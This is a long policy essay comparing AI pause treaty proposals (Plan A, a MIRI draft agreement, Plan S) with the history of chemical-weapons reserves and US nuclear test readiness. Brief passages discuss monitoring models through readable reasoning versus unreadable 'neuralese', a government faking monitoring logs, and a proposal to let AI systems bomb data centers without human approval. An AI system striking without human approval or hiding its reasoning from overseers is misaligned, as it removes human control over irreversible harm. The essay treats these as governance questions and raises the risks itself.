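The foreign sites have drawn ridicule. One critic doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centers in their country when it had been chosen as a soft target. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a survey of responses to the scenario, Zvi Mowshowitz does not consider this an especially hard part of the problem if the economics work. He treats the whole scheme as a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Kokotajlo says that other countries could take Canada's place. Mongolia has no AI industry, and it could ask for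 money, part ownership or the right to see what goes on inside in return for hosting the sites.

A third major AI power would complicate matters further. If Europe reached the frontier, it might put some data centers within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European violation without China's help. Forethought warns that China and Europe could cheat together, and the United States could not shut down all their chips.

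### Would anyone press the button?

The name recalls mutually assured destruction, in which a country refrains from a nuclear attack because its victim would strike back. Forethought points out that the same reasoning, applied to data centers, would discourage a country from destroying its rival's chips, since the rival would destroy that country's chips in return. Plan A, however, depends on governments being willing to destroy a rival's chips first.

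They would also have to be quick. An intelligence explosion on the chips of the late 2030s might take days, and a cheat could copy its trained models to a safe place before it lost its data centers. Kokotajlo relies on publicity to catch violations quickly. Under Plan A, logs of what the training centers are doing would go online continuously for rival companies and foreign governments to examine, whereas monthly inspections would let a company misbehave between visits. This would help most against a company that breaks the rules openly. A government that had secretly tampered with the monitoring system could keep publishing false logs while it cheated.

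The harder problem is the economic damage a full response would do. By the late 2030s much of the economy would run on AI, and the response would wreck factories and robots too. Forethought doubts that leaders would accept this to stop something that might turn out to be harmless. Presidents also change, and public support for a pause can fade.

Kokotajlo wants destruction to have a high economic cost, because governments might otherwise threaten it over tariffs. He told 80,000 Hours that governments should be willing to carry it out only to prevent something worse, such as a rival about to gain complete dominance. He also accepts that the threat could fail. In his example, a new American president favors AI, safety research has gone well, and US companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are unconvinced, but they think things will probably be fine and do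 not want to ruin the world economy over a smaller risk. The United States goes ahead, expecting them not to carry out the threat.

Kokotajlo still prefers that outcome to an unregulated race, because the world would have had several extra years to study the problem. That is a fair defense of the plan as a whole, but in making it he concedes that the threat deters only violations that look disastrous to the country that has to respond. A project with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe might go unpunished.

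Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the stock of chips grows. These systems would bomb the data centers without human approval when they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy a large part of the world economy before anyone could check it.

### Who would gain from a collapse

Plan A would divide active compute and compute in cold storage very differently. By 2040 the United States would hold 35 percent of active compute, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent. Cold storage would keep the shares from before the deal, which Forethought gives as 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for the rest of the world.

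The table gives these shares as amounts, in units of 1 percent of the world's compute before the deal. The amounts assume that active compute grows 10,000-fold by 2040, as Forethought's two growth figures imply, and that cold storage is only as large as the original stock.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active compute, 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Share of cold-storage compute | 80% | 8% | 12% |
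| Active compute, in units | 350,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 |
| Cold-storage compute, in units | 80 | 8 | 12 |

While the agreement holds, the United States has 1.75 times as much active compute as China. If all the active chips are destroyed, everyone loses more than 99.9 percent of their computing power, but the United States is left with ten times as much as China. The rest of the world, which had the largest share, is left with 12 percent of what remains.

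This makes China's threat to retaliate less believable than the American one, even though China's threat has to restrain the leading AI power. If China cheated, the United States could destroy Chinese data centers, lose its own, and end up with a larger relative lead than before. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing at a disadvantage of less than two to one and forcing a return to ten to one. By then, the American government might also have copied its best models out of the data centers.

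A collapse in which nobody destroyed anything would suit China much better. It would keep its 20 percent and everything it had learned from published American research. Plan A can restore the old balance of chips. But Forethought notes that even after full destruction, China would keep what it had learned and probably most of the latest chip technology.

The lopsided reserve fails Schelling's test, since a country with a tenfold advantage could expect to win the race that followed a breakdown. An equal reserve would pass more easily, but the United States would have to give up most of its lead to create one and might refuse to sign. Dividing the chips in cold storage in proportion to each country's old share lets governments join without fearing that a breakdown will leave them with a smaller share than they started with, but it also gives the strongest party the least to fear from a breakdown.

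The greatest danger is a one-sided strike. If China destroyed the American data centers and kept its own, it would have 200,000 units against 80, a lead of 2,500 to one. The United States could gain an even larger lead the same way. Each government therefore has an incentive to protect its own sites while keeping the other's exposed, for instance by secretly disabling the kill switches or preparing to fly in troops. Forethought proposes banning a country's armed forces from the area around its own data centers. Without a rule like this, a crisis would set off a race to strike first, similar to the race that critics feared from virtual arsenals.

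### Settling disputes short of destruction

Most disagreements under an AI treaty would be about research that one government considers risky and another considers safe. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) that Plan A offers almost no help in settling them. The plan explains at length how governments would monitor their rivals and how they could destroy each other's compute, but it has no procedure for deciding what to forbid.

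This gap appears in the scenario's own example, set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Such a system could be very valuable, but safety checks made before its release would no longer be reliable. Chinese regulators approve the work, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In the scenario, governments generally ban what most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

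1a3orn objects that agreements are supposed to narrow the room for this kind of contest. Members of the World Trade Organization accepted a system for settling disputes so that the stronger country would not simply win each time. Two governments that had made their economies vulnerable to each other would want at least as much protection, and 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to hold "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". 1a3orn doesn't think the missing details are just an oversight, because with only two main parties there is no neutral majority, and neither party is likely to give other countries the deciding vote.

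One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred its choice, but would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one that worked. In the meantime, the author said, open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), a reply to a different critic, adds that American and Chinese regulators would coordinate bans on the most dangerous research and that anyone could inspect the evidence behind them. It denies that the plan creates a central planner and calls 1a3orn's criticism constructive.

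Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a worried government has some options between talk and destruction. It could impose tariffs or trade controls, or leave the other country out of the next Olympics. The more a project frightened other countries, the harder they would push and the less likely the project would be to go ahead. Countries already settle many quarrels this way. But ordinary pressure takes weeks or months, and it favors whichever side can better withstand a trade war.

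1a3orn answered that the missing procedure would stop governments from signing, because the threat from AI is vague and uncertain, while the power that a rival would gain over their economy is definite. The rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI. If the Chinese economy depended less on AI chips than the American one, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both. Chinese leaders might worry about an unstable American president. The first fear conflicts with the compute figures, which favor the United States after a collapse. Nobody can know in advance which effect would be larger, because that depends on how each country had come to use its chips.

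The reply that a loose agreement can be better than none is right, but it does not address the point about adoption. That point matters especially for a reserve, because the case for holding one in common rests on the parties agreeing beforehand when to use it. Under Plan A, the parties declare and inspect their chips, but each government decides alone when to destroy the other's. Kokotajlo lists several occasions for doing so: a dangerous project that continues despite all protests, a party that stops sharing information, or an unrelated war over Taiwan. A treaty could turn such a list into rules. It could also use the kill switches for milder penalties, such as withholding codes from one data center for a month, although these would bring back the petty threats that Kokotajlo wants to avoid.

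Written rules would still need facts that both sides accept. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but 1a3orn argues that with AI the alarm would come from a panel of quarrelsome experts trying to agree on whether a line of research had become dangerous. Everyone could see from public logs what a company was doing and still disagree about how risky it was. Kokotajlo agrees that this is the weak point, and says his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something that is in fact very dangerous.

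## The case for giving up the capacity to resume

Plan A needs a threat of mutual destruction because it would let the parties build up so much compute. Critics of standby capacity would rather the parties not have that compute at all. A government that lacks the means to restart cannot cheat quickly, so its rivals have more time to notice a violation and stop it by other means. However, an honest party also loses the ability to restart quickly.

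The argument is stronger for AI than for nuclear tests, because a second country racing to build a superintelligence that nobody can control would only add to the danger.

### The chemical weapons reserve

The United States once planned to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons, which it was negotiating to ban, but later dropped the plan. President George H. W. Bush described the reserve in a speech to the United Nations on September 25, 1989 (George H. W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989). He offered to destroy 98 percent of American chemical weapons in the first eight years of a treaty, provided the Soviet Union joined. The United States would destroy the last 2 percent within ten years, but only once every country capable of making chemical weapons had signed. In a statement a month later, he made the condition stricter by requiring the other capable countries to eliminate their own stocks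 (George H. W. Bush Presidential Library).

Bush counted more than 20 countries that had chemical weapons or could produce them. Any one of them could have kept the American reserve in place by staying out of the treaty. Unlike a readiness hedge, the reserve consisted of finished weapons and guarded against countries outside the treaty as well as members that cheated. But its purpose was similar, because it would have let the United States answer a chemical attack in kind.

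By then, forty countries had been negotiating a treaty in Geneva for five years, and some experts doubted they would ever finish, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bush Challenges USSR on Chemical Arms*. In June 1990 Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons by 2002.

Bush gave up the reserve on May 13, 1991. In his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991), he committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the treaty taking effect. He also promised that the country would not use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation, once the treaty was in force. He wanted to speed up the negotiations, and he said the Gulf War had shown that "unscrupulous regimes" would threaten people with these weapons as long as the weapons existed. He proposed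 replacing the reserve with inspections of suspected sites, a ban on trading weapons-related materials with countries outside the treaty, and sanctions for violations.

The talks then moved faster. According to a timeline by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States accepted a complete draft in July 1992 and 130 countries signed the treaty in January 1993. It entered into force in April 1997. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a conservative critique of the treaty, complains that Bush's 1991 decision helped to put the talks "on the fast track". It gives equal credit to a second American concession, on inspections. The end of the Cold War and a compromise draft from Australia probably also helped, so the effect of dropping the reserve is hard to isolate. But giving it up at least did not prevent a treaty, and it removed a condition that any holdout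 could have exploited.

The United States could make the decision because it had other ways to respond to a chemical attack. The Heritage Foundation wanted to keep chemical munitions as a deterrent, but it also wanted the government to reserve the right to respond with nuclear weapons in extraordinary circumstances. A country that gave up its capacity to resume AI development would also need some other way to respond to a violation.

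### The arithmetic of "dry tinder"

Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who called Plan A's growing compute "dry tinder," imagines a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds large dry-wood structures to help manage the fire. If the fire gets in later, it spreads much faster. Davidson says the comparison is flawed, partly because the people in his story have to let the fire through eventually.

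Davidson bases his numbers on the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases multiply the speed by 5 × 5, or 25. Four multiply it by 5<sup>4</sup>, or 625, which he rounds to 600. If compute grows by a factor of *C*, the speed-up is 5<sup>log<sub>10</sub> *C*</sup>.

The table applies this rule to an explosion that would have taken a year on the chips of 2030. The last column shows the result if each tenfold increase only doubled the speed.

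| Compute, relative to 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion | Length if each tenfold rise only doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 | 5 | 73 days | 6 months |
| 100 (start of 2033) | 25 | 15 days | 3 months |
| 10,000 (2040) | 625 | 14 hours | 23 days |

These figures are rough. In Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then by 25 to 100 percent a year from 2034. That range alone puts the speed-up in 2040 between about 240 and 1,600. The estimate of a fivefold speed-up is even less certain, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion and the rule has to hold across four successive tenfold increases in compute. But the argument can hold despite a large error, because even in the last column, governments in 2040 would have about three weeks to detect a violation, agree on what it meant and act.

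Better algorithms would accumulate along with the chips, because companies would publish even the methods that governments then forbade them to use. A government that abandoned the agreement could start using all the forbidden methods almost immediately. The number of countries and companies with enough chips for a fast intelligence explosion would also grow during the 2030s.

### An unstable pause and a faster race

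Davidson expects the pause to become unstable. If one project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, it might gain a decisive advantage before anyone stopped it. A government that suspected a rival of trying this would be tempted to try it first. Inspectors who took a week to confirm a violation would be fast enough in 2030 but too slow in 2040.

Davidson also expects a worse race if the agreement fails. Developers would have days, instead of the months they might once have had, to check each new model before using it to build the next. Safety research done during the pause would lessen the danger. He is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but objects that compute growth could cancel some of what the delay achieves.

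How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without a pause. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly increase the risk. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented a fast explosion and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, a pause that ended the shortage could create a new danger. People who are moderately worried about AI therefore have more reason to fear a buildup of chips during a pause than people who are nearly certain of disaster.

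### Limiting hardware first

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Plan A does roughly the opposite, since it holds back algorithms and gets most of its progress from more chips.

The main argument for Plan A's approach is that progress through compute is probably safer. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that write out their reasoning in words. If chips were scarce, developers would have to get more out of smaller models, perhaps by letting them reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read. A supervisor who can read a model's reasoning is more likely to notice if it is planning something harmful.

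Forethought accepts that this is a serious drawback of limiting hardware. Davidson answers that developers will eventually have to learn to make neuralese systems safe anyway. Under Plan A, they would have help from more capable AI whose reasoning they could read, but they would be working amid a large stock of hardware that could fuel rapid AI progress. Under his alternative, they would have help from less capable AI but could go more slowly and stop more easily.

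Algorithms are also easier to steal than chips, so a secret project could benefit from progress made in the open. Davidson suggests better security and a preference for methods that only work on very large numbers of chips, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

He is unsure which approach is safer, but leans toward limiting hardware first because it keeps more options open. Governments that start with few chips can build more later, but those that start by building data centers would face enormous resistance if they later decided to destroy them.

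This is a good argument about chips, but it overlooks that algorithms are even harder to take back. Governments can dismantle a data center, at great expense, but they cannot make researchers forget a discovery. If allowing slow progress in algorithms turned out to be a mistake, adding chips would make the new algorithms more dangerous.

### What the MIRI draft removes and leaves running

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would restrict progress in both chips and algorithms. They dislike banning research but think limits on training would soon fail without a ban. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. The largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, would need about two years to perform the 10<sup>24</sup> operations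 at which the ban on training begins. After five more years of progress at the historical rate, the same chips could reach the same capability in about three days. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers would have less compute for experiments, but a single discovery can save several years' worth of chips.

The draft treats the various parts of a country's AI capacity very differently:

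| Capacity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Existing chips | Owners move larger clusters into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days and keep using them |
| New chips | Factories continue production under monitoring; the council that runs the agreement may cap annual output |
| Chip-making equipment | Sales and transfers need the council's approval |
| Existing models | People keep using them, but developers may not retrain them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
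| Better algorithms and AI chips | Governments prohibit or closely monitor the research |
| Researchers | Officials interview them and track where they work |

The possible cap on output is meant to prevent breakout. Factories could replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but no country could stockpile enough chips to race ahead after leaving the treaty. The cap would limit the growth that worries Davidson, if the council chose to impose it.

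Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which would make a violator take longer to build superintelligence. But they thought monitoring could work and the benefits of existing AI were worth keeping. Access to supervised chips would also give countries a reason to join. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The large powers would therefore keep a good deal of leftover capacity without calling it a reserve. They would find it harder to keep their research staff ready. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. In a later post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI proposes funding jobs in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for rogue states to hire.

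In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. They warned that once models could, an agreement would have to restrict running them as well as training them. Models have improved much since then, so leaving the data centers running is now a bigger concession.

### Enforcement without a right to resume

Under the draft, a party accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order a remedy. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China and act only by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself.

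Any party with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could still turn to sabotage or attack on its own. It would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other parties would have promised in advance not to retaliate.

This is the draft's substitute for resumption, and it is more convincing against a small country than against a nuclear power. If China bombed an American data center, a clause forbidding retaliation might not restrain an American president. MIRI also concedes that states with their own chips "may abandon compliance with the agreement and join the race instead" if they are not certain they can stop a rival's project. Leftover chips would then serve as a hedge for the strongest parties, whether or not the treaty allowed one.

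The withdrawal terms have a similar weakness. A departing state would have to spend its 12 months' notice helping the others certify that it could no longer build dangerous AI, and it would remain open to attack afterward if it tried. But a government that had decided to race would have little reason to surrender its chips before it left. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite heavy sanctions.

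The draft's commentary suggests that parties could add stronger measures, including the kill switches and foreign sites that Plan A relies on. An agreement that leaves large numbers of chips in place seems to need a way to disable them, even if it excludes Plan A's growth in compute.

### Plan S and dismantling the chip supply

The AI Futures Project discusses Plan S, a shutdown of frontier AI development, as an alternative to Plan A. The version it finds most appealing would stop AI from becoming more capable for at least three to five years. Developers would then move toward superintelligence much more slowly than under Plan A.

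The project ranks Plan S below Plan A, though above lighter forms of regulation. Its main objection is that the shutdown would probably break down eventually and the race would start again. It expects Plan A to break down too, but by then researchers would have spent years studying more capable AI and learning how to make it safe. A shutdown would give researchers more time, but they wouldn't have those more capable systems to study.

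Some supporters of a shutdown would answer this objection by proposing to dismantle the chip supply. Governments would buy back and destroy AI chips, close the factories that make them and scrap the specialized machines inside. The industry is concentrated enough to make this possible. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Closing the factories would also be expensive for industries outside AI, because some of the production lines also make smartphone chips.

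If such an agreement collapsed, countries would have to rebuild factories and supply chains before they could resume frontier training. Rebuilding could take a decade or more and would be hard to hide, so the other parties would have years to negotiate or intervene. This is the strongest reply to the claim that a ban only postpones the race, because the race would restart from much further back.

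But destroying chips would make the hidden ones more valuable. Under Plan A, if total compute grew 10,000-fold by 2040, the missing 1.5 percent of existing chips would be less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the world's supply. If governments destroyed all the chips they could find, the hidden ones would be nearly all that remained. A secret project that also found better algorithms might then come close to automating AI research while no other country had the means to compete.

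Hidden chips would wear out, and a country without factories could not replace them. Scher and colleagues also argue that governments must track down existing chips because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. That is right if the fear is an uncontrollable superintelligence, since a secret project with a given number of chips is no safer when other countries have more. But a government that mainly fears domination by a rival will care about its share of the chips. It may refuse to scrap its own unless it is confident that the rival has scrapped nearly all of theirs.

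## How long test readiness lasted after 1963

The United States rehearsed a return to atmospheric testing at full scale every year from 1964 to 1968, but it cut the program in 1969 and closed it in 1975, although the 1963 treaty is still in force. This history casts doubt on a common assumption in debates over whether a treaty should let its parties keep the means to restart a restricted activity, which is that the parties will still have those means when they need them.

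### What Safeguard C bought

An atmospheric test requires much more than a bomb. An aircraft or rocket has to carry the bomb to the right point, other aircraft have to be in position to measure the explosion, and others have to fly through the cloud afterward to collect debris. Ground crews handle weather forecasts, radio links and the safety of people downwind. In 1962 the United States had to assemble all of this quickly. According to its history of the readiness program, Sandia, the weapons engineering laboratory in New Mexico, shipped more than 1.3 million pounds of equipment within six weeks. When malfunctions put the Thor rocket out of action for four months, Sandia's engineers designed and built a replacement in two months.

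The readiness program was supposed to make that kind of scramble unnecessary. Its forward base, Johnston Island, was about 700 nautical miles from Honolulu and had an airfield and rocket launch pads. In Hawaii, crews assembled test devices and loaded bombers at Barbers Point, and Sandia launched instrument rockets from Kauai. The Air Force formed a unit at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico with aircraft ready to begin a test series at any time. Engineers also turned three Air Force 707 jets into flying laboratories, called NC-135s, for Sandia and the two warhead design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore.

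The Defense Department shared the work with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that then developed American nuclear weapons. They planned a "dry run" near Johnston Island for mid-October 1964, using aircraft and unloaded weapons, to find out how fast they could resume testing. They had in mind resuming within two or three months of a Soviet breach, according to *Nuclear Tests* (1964), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The next year's exercise ran from mid-November to mid-December. A notice from Jensen, a classification officer, lists about 1,500 people, two B-52 bombers, the three NC-135 flying laboratories, some 27 support aircraft and a few ships. The bombers dropped dummy weapons full of devices that imitated the magnetic and radiation effects of a nuclear explosion for the NC-135 crews to measure.

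By 1965 planners could commit to a first test two months after a presidential order, a target they called "GO + 2 months". It covered bombs dropped from aircraft and some missile launches. The annual exercises gave the government evidence that it could meet the target.

Officials presented the first costs of readiness in October 1963, at a hearing published as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963). The AEC raised its operating budget for weapons that year from $688 million to $783 million. Atmospheric readiness and additional underground tests together added about $110 million, partly offset by $15 million in savings elsewhere in the weapons program. The AEC paid for the increase with unspent balances from the previous year and cuts to other programs, mainly uranium purchases, so Congress did not have to appropriate more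 money.

The AEC also asked for $17.9 million for 12 construction projects. Eleven were at the weapons laboratories, including a larger cafeteria at Livermore, and one was at the Nevada Test Site; none was in the Pacific. Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman on the committee, estimated that all four safeguards would cost about $1 billion in capital and $250 million a year to run. The AEC's request was far smaller, but the Defense Department paid for its share separately, so the program was not necessarily short of money. Hosmer also said he did not know whether anyone was in overall charge.

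### The cut of October 1969

In October 1969, four years after reaching the two-month target, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Defense Department decided to spend less and accept a slower response. They told Congress that technical reasons and budget pressures had both led to this decision, according to the AEC's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970).

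The technical reasons probably involved a change in what the military wanted to test. By 1968 planners had shifted their emphasis from dropping bombs from aircraft to exploding warheads at high altitude, largely to develop defenses against missiles. High-altitude tests need rockets and more elaborate instruments, so a bomber crew that could be ready in two months was less useful than it had been in 1963.

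The two agencies ended their joint exercises, flew the diagnostic aircraft less and cut contractor support by about half, keeping only a minimum of key people. They stopped maintaining the rockets stocked on Kauai to sample debris. Engineers would build only prototypes of new instruments and order the rest after a decision to test. This saving was sensible, since instruments bought in 1969 might have been out of date by the time anyone used them, but it lengthened the restart delay.

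Officials told Congress that the main effect would be on time, both before the first test and over the whole series that followed. A resumed series might raise unexpected questions, and the scientists would then need time to change their plans.

By September 1970 the AEC had lent, licensed or closed most of its buildings in Hawaii, with the right to take them back. The Post Office was among the new tenants. On Johnston Island, workers had moved the rocket launchers into climate-controlled storage. The AEC had disposed of vehicles, shop equipment, office furniture and construction machinery, and it expected that if testing resumed it would have to reacquire most of the equipment it needed. Seven committees, boards and working groups were still meeting or standing by to plan a return to testing.

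In 1970, seven years after the Senate vote, the AEC expected to need five or six months to arrange the first tests of new devices, and 12 to 14 months to arrange high-altitude tests for Spartan, an antimissile interceptor. Kennedy's government had prepared its 1962 series in 174 days, a little under six months, without a standby program. Safeguard C was meant to improve on that improvised effort, but the AEC expected even the first tests of new devices to take about as long to prepare. The comparison is a little unfair to the planners of 1970, who had to allow for a less practiced workforce than the one in 1962, which had tested in the Pacific only four years earlier.

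### The long end of Safeguard C

Meanwhile, the weapons laboratories were getting much of what they wanted from underground tests. In November 1971 they exploded a warhead for the Spartan missile more than a mile beneath Amchitka Island, Alaska. The AEC's readiness office had arranged to share its water-wave specialists with that test. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly restricted the missile defenses that the high-altitude tests would have supported.

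The government sharply reduced the readiness program in 1974. Sandia attributes the loss of funding to a growing recognition that atmospheric testing would not resume. It says the program ended in 1975, after the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford removed the word "promptly" from Safeguard C. Medalia, the congressional analyst, dates Ford's change to 1976, which would mean Ford weakened the commitment after the program had already ended.

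The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that in July 1977 the Chiefs nevertheless judged support for Safeguard C "adequate" in their fifteenth status report on the safeguards, which covered July 1975 to September 1976. They rated underground testing and the laboratories, both still very active, only "marginally adequate". The rating for Safeguard C makes sense if the Chiefs were measuring it against Ford's weaker wording. Regular reports to the defense secretary had done little to prevent the decline, since a declining program can still pass every review if the standard is lowered too.

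Some of the base remained after the program ended. In September 1984 the Energy and Defense departments agreed to keep Johnston available for atmospheric tests and to run other experiments there and in Hawaii so that the facilities would stay usable. By then the Army was storing chemical weapons on the island, and it began burning them there in 1990. Congress ended the formal commitment in 1993 by barring spending on atmospheric readiness. Safeguard C had lasted about 30 years as a policy and about 12 as a funded program, and crews had regularly rehearsed for it for about five.

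### The Joint Chiefs and the fear of lost skills

The loss of atmospheric readiness did not alarm the Joint Chiefs much, because weapons designers were still testing underground. The Chiefs worried much more about a comprehensive ban, which President Carter was negotiating with the Soviet Union and Britain in the late 1970s. They wrote in 1977 that if underground tests stopped, the laboratories' activities would become critical to keeping a working deterrent.

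In April 1978 they gave several reasons for continuing to test. Designers had to find and correct faults in existing weapons, replace weapons that had reached the end of their stockpile life, and adapt warheads to new missiles. A staff paper for their chairman that July described how a ban might affect the two sides differently. Soviet scientists could keep their skills by secretly carrying out tests too small for American monitors to detect, while American scientists who obeyed the ban would lose the expertise to design new warheads.

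This is a more serious danger than the one Safeguard C addressed. A country that lacks aircraft can buy more, but training designers may take years, and the people who could have trained them may have retired. Cheating would also keep the violator's own people in practice, so the gap between the two countries could widen without a dramatic breakout.

In June 1978 the Chiefs judged that a three-year ban followed by testing would be less risky than a five-year ban with no assurance that testing would resume. They still saw serious risks in the shorter ban, but thought safeguards, particularly assured resumption of testing when the treaty expired, could offset some of them.

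A fixed date also helps with Kennedy's objection of March 1962, that top scientists would not keep preparing for a test that might never happen. Designers might wait three years for a test series their government had scheduled. But such a treaty commits its parties to much less. In September 1978 the Chiefs themselves doubted that a ban lasting three to five years, with an announced option to resume, would do much to discourage other countries from developing nuclear weapons. The negotiations ended without a treaty.

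In December 1977 the Chiefs also objected to basing a test ban on speculation that future technology would keep the stockpile reliable. The United States later relied on such technology in place of testing.

### Readiness in Nevada

Underground tests continued at a declining rate. The United States averaged 43 tests a year in the 1960s, including its last atmospheric series, and 17 in the 1980s. The last U.S. test, Divider, took place in Nevada in September 1992, according to the Defense News article *Experts* (Losey, 2025).

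In a 1993 directive, President Clinton called for the country to be ready to test underground within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). This was at least 12 times as long as the two months promised for atmospheric tests in 1965.

When Clinton committed the United States to seeking a complete ban in 1995, he attached six safeguards, which carried over to the comprehensive treaty he signed the following year. They resemble the four of 1963 but differ in important ways:

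- **Safeguard A** replaced aggressive underground testing with a "stockpile stewardship" program, which would maintain confidence in the weapons by other scientific means.
- **Safeguard B** repeated the 1963 promise of modern laboratories.
- **Safeguard C** promised to keep the basic capability to resume banned tests if the treaty no longer bound the United States.
- **Safeguard D** promised better monitoring of the treaty.
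- **Safeguard E** promised better intelligence about other countries' nuclear weapons programs.
- **Safeguard F** said that the president, in consultation with Congress, would be prepared to withdraw if officials could no longer certify a type of weapon that was critical to deterrence.

Safeguard F changed the main purpose of the capacity to test. In 1963 Safeguard C was chiefly an answer to Soviet cheating. Since the 1990s officials have mostly said the country might need to test if one of its own weapons developed a fault. A wait of two or three years may be acceptable in that case, since the rest of the arsenal would still work while engineers studied the problem. The same wait is much harder to justify if a rival has already begun testing.

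In the early 2000s the George W. Bush administration set a goal of shortening the delay to 18 months, and Congress wrote that figure into the defense authorization law for 2004. But the committees that controlled the money were reluctant to pay for it, and the goal did not last. Since fiscal year 2010 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, has given test readiness no separate funding and has paid for the relevant work through other programs.

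Test readiness in Nevada has therefore changed from a deliberate standby program into leftover capacity. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan* still requires NNSA to cover test readiness in a plan it updates every year.

| Period | Kind of test | Promised time after a decision to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Atmospheric | 2–3 months |
| 1965 | Atmospheric: air drops and some missile launches | 2 months |
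| 1970 plan | Atmospheric: early tests of new devices | 5–6 months |
| 1970 plan | High-altitude tests for Spartan | 12–14 months |
| After Ford's change | Atmospheric | No longer "promptly" |
| 1993 | Underground | 24–36 months |
| Early 2000s goal | Underground | 18 months |
| 2022 policy | Underground: existing weapon, limited instruments | 36 months |
| 2025 | Underground | 24–36 months, or 6–10 months for a simple test |

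### Quick tests and useful tests

The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. The 2022 policy, which President Biden set in a national security memorandum, gives NNSA up to 36 months to explode a weapon from the existing stockpile with limited instruments. Yet the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports that a "simple" test would take six to ten months. Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada* quotes Drew Walter, a Pentagon official, who also spoke of a quick test "within months".

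The 36 months may be an outer limit, and the shorter period may be an estimate of what engineers could do in an emergency. Legal waivers alone cannot explain the difference, because the 2022 policy assumes that the government will overcome the legal and regulatory barriers. Both figures are estimates, because nobody has tested them with a full rehearsal like those of the 1960s.

A simple test would mostly be a political act. Engineers would explode a weapon they already understood underground, with few instruments, to show other governments that the United States was willing to test and still knew how. Weapons designers would learn little from it, whereas a fully instrumented test would give them detailed measurements for correcting a fault or improving a design.

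This difference matters when test readiness is meant as a hedge against violations, because a hurried explosion in Nevada would show resolve, but American designers would not learn from it what a violator had learned. The relevant delay is therefore the time needed to carry out a useful test. In practice the delay is longer, because scientists also need time to analyze the results and apply them.

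Scheber (2025), in the Journal of Policy & Strategy, wants the United States to restore its ability to carry out a fully instrumented test within two years. He proposes that Congress appropriate the money in advance and hold it in an "escrow" account until preparations begin. Officials could then start work without waiting for a budget, and they couldn't spend the money on something else, as happened with much of the support for Safeguard C. But funding alone wouldn't keep staff in practice, so the plan would work only if NNSA also repaired the gaps that Scheber wants it to look for.

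*The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Research Council report cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that environmental, health and safety rules affect the response time more than technical needs or facility repairs do. A president could declare a national emergency and waive those rules. That would be faster, but people in Nevada would bear more of the risk, and the government would be waiving protections to meet a timetable it had set itself.

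### What simulation can replace

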